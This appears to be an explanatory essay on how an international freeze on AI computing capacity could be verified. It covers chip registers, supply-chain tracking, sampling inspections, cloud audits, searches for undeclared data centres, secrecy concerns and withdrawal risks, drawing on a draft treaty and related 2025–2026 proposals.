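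The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, has drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would require each country to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Each declaration would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but they would be monitored. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

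The draft gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all these clusters. Its appendix has a slower timetable, with monitoring of clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Negotiators would have to correct the mismatch, because a country that took the two years allowed by the appendix could violate the treaty's 120-day deadline.

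The draft's consolidation rules apply to chips and have no separate category for unfinished buildings. An owner could complete an empty shell and fill it with chips, as long as the country declared the chips and accepted monitoring. All five sites in the example could therefore go ahead. The United States and China, the treaty's two leading members, could limit growth by capping annual production of AI chips, but the draft makes this cap optional.

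Other plans also focus more on counting chips than on limiting them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include a cap on chip production. Under Plan A, a 2026 AI Futures Project proposal summarised by Gan, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres while the United States and China paused from 2035 to 2040. That pause is almost twice as long as the longest agreement in the examples above.

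### Following chips from factory to site

A freeze could control exempt sites by limiting their chips, which are easier to count than construction progress is to measure. Once the two states had agreed how much computing power a site could have, inspectors would only need to compare chip deliveries with that limit.

Verification is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track each chip from manufacture through packaging, testing and server assembly to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

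After installation, a country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report 1,000 chips as scrap, repair them and install them somewhere else.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site has 700,000 H100s on the register, and the owner has secretly moved 1 percent of them to another building. Those 7,000 chips would need about 10 megawatts. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the register and look for them at the site, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes the owner has not replaced the missing chips with dummies.

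Older chips are the hardest to account for because nobody tracked them from the factory. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them afterwards. Sales records would help with ordinary purchases but not with smuggled chips. The draft treaty estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy unmonitored chips or offer their owners cheap electricity at a monitored site. An amnesty would probably also be necessary, since few owners would come forward if a declaration could be used to prosecute them.

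China's growing chip industry is another difficulty. A register based on TSMC's output would miss chips from Chinese factories, so American inspectors would need access to those factories too. China would presumably demand similar access in return.

Remote location checks could reduce the number of visits. In one method, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with a digital signature. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is still in a large country, but not which building it is in.

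Existing chips would need new software for such checks, and their owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues regard software tracking as useful against private smugglers but not against a determined state. Software tracking also covers only registered chips.

A country under a freeze on chips within its borders could still rent computing power abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud companies to address this. The cloud company would calculate the total operations run for each customer by multiplying the number of chips used, their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the time they ran. Auditors would review the company's usage logs and billing records. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow in one training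 run.

For a capacity freeze, auditors would ask how many chips the customer could use at any one time. Customers could divide their work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share records. Sharing records is hard in one country and would be harder across several, some of them outside the agreement.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Even a perfect register of declared chips cannot reveal a site that a state has left out. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the hardest part of verification, and the first to fail as smaller sites begin to matter.

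A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A system with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

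The test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide. A state could put chips in an old factory or underground, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many advanced AI chips one state could be hiding. Of about 20.2 million such chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Many of the others probably belong to small companies or known Chinese buyers, which leaves perhaps a million with no known owner. If these were all H100s in one place, they would need about 1.4 gigawatts. They are almost certainly spread among many owners, so one state is unlikely to be hiding that many.

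The danger posed by a hidden site depends on whether the agreement limits training or total capacity. By the draft treaty's calculations, 10,000 H100s could exceed its limit for a training run in just over a day. But they would use only about 14 megawatts, or less than 0.3 percent of the 5 gigawatts in the example. Getting one unfinished 1-gigawatt site wrongly exempted could gain a state as much capacity as hiding about 70 sites of that size. Negotiators of a capacity freeze should therefore put more effort into the list of exempt sites than a treaty on training would require.

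Satellites may miss a secret data centre, but any of the electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers it needs could reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a whistleblower does not stand out by asking for one. They note that hundreds of people work on a leading AI model, but that this number may fall as AI takes over more of the work. Automation may weaken whistleblowing less under a capacity freeze than under a limit on training, because people would still have to build and repair a hidden site.

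### What is ready now

| Method | Readiness | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and registers | Ready | A state can leave things out |
| On-site inspections | Ready | They need many inspectors and miss unknown sites |
| Tracking new chips | Feasible with access to the factories | It does not cover chips sold earlier |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready with little preparation | A small, loyal team can keep a secret |
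| Power sensors and network devices | Still in development | They may require millions of new devices |
| Chips that refuse to run without a licence | Perhaps two to five years away | A state may be able to break their security |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today but warns that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which combine surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible. Ordinary inspections should be enough to confirm that an exempt site has roughly the agreed number of chips, but they could not establish what an expert team had hidden inside the chips.

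Security features in chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If a flaw was built into the hardware, the owner might have to replace every chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An exempt site with no chips yet would be easier to verify, because the two states could require more secure chips and install sensors before it opened.

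### Secrecy

States may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, and a foreign inspector might steal designs or plant a device. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that a declaration of who owns which chips is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips have done. A capacity freeze mainly requires the ownership declaration, so it should be easier to accept than a treaty that requires inspectors to examine training.

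Military data centres are harder to verify than civilian ones. The draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less access to them and rely more on automatic monitoring, which is not ready yet. Until it is, a state could put exempt capacity under military control and legitimately limit inspectors' access. Negotiators could reduce this risk by exempting only sites that accept full inspections.

Gan acknowledges that the model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the harm to a state's security from being monitored by a rival. If that harm is large, an agreement would end sooner than the model predicts, or never begin.

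### Leaving the agreement after finishing the sites

A state could obey every rule, finish its exempt sites and then withdraw, and inspectors would have no violation to report before it gave notice. In the example, the rival could sign a freeze with a 30 percent cutoff, grow from 5 to 9 gigawatts under the agreement's protection, and leave with more computing power than the first state.

The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They also suggest devices that would let the United States and China permanently switch off each other's chips, though a rival could misuse or disable such a device.

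A more modest safeguard would be to release chips for the exempt sites in stages. Each state could install another gigawatt of chips only after inspectors had confirmed the other's previous gigawatt. If one state left halfway through, it would have at most about a gigawatt more than if both had kept in step. This works only if the two states control each other's chip supply or can stop their own factories from delivering early. China's domestic chip industry makes the first condition less likely every year.
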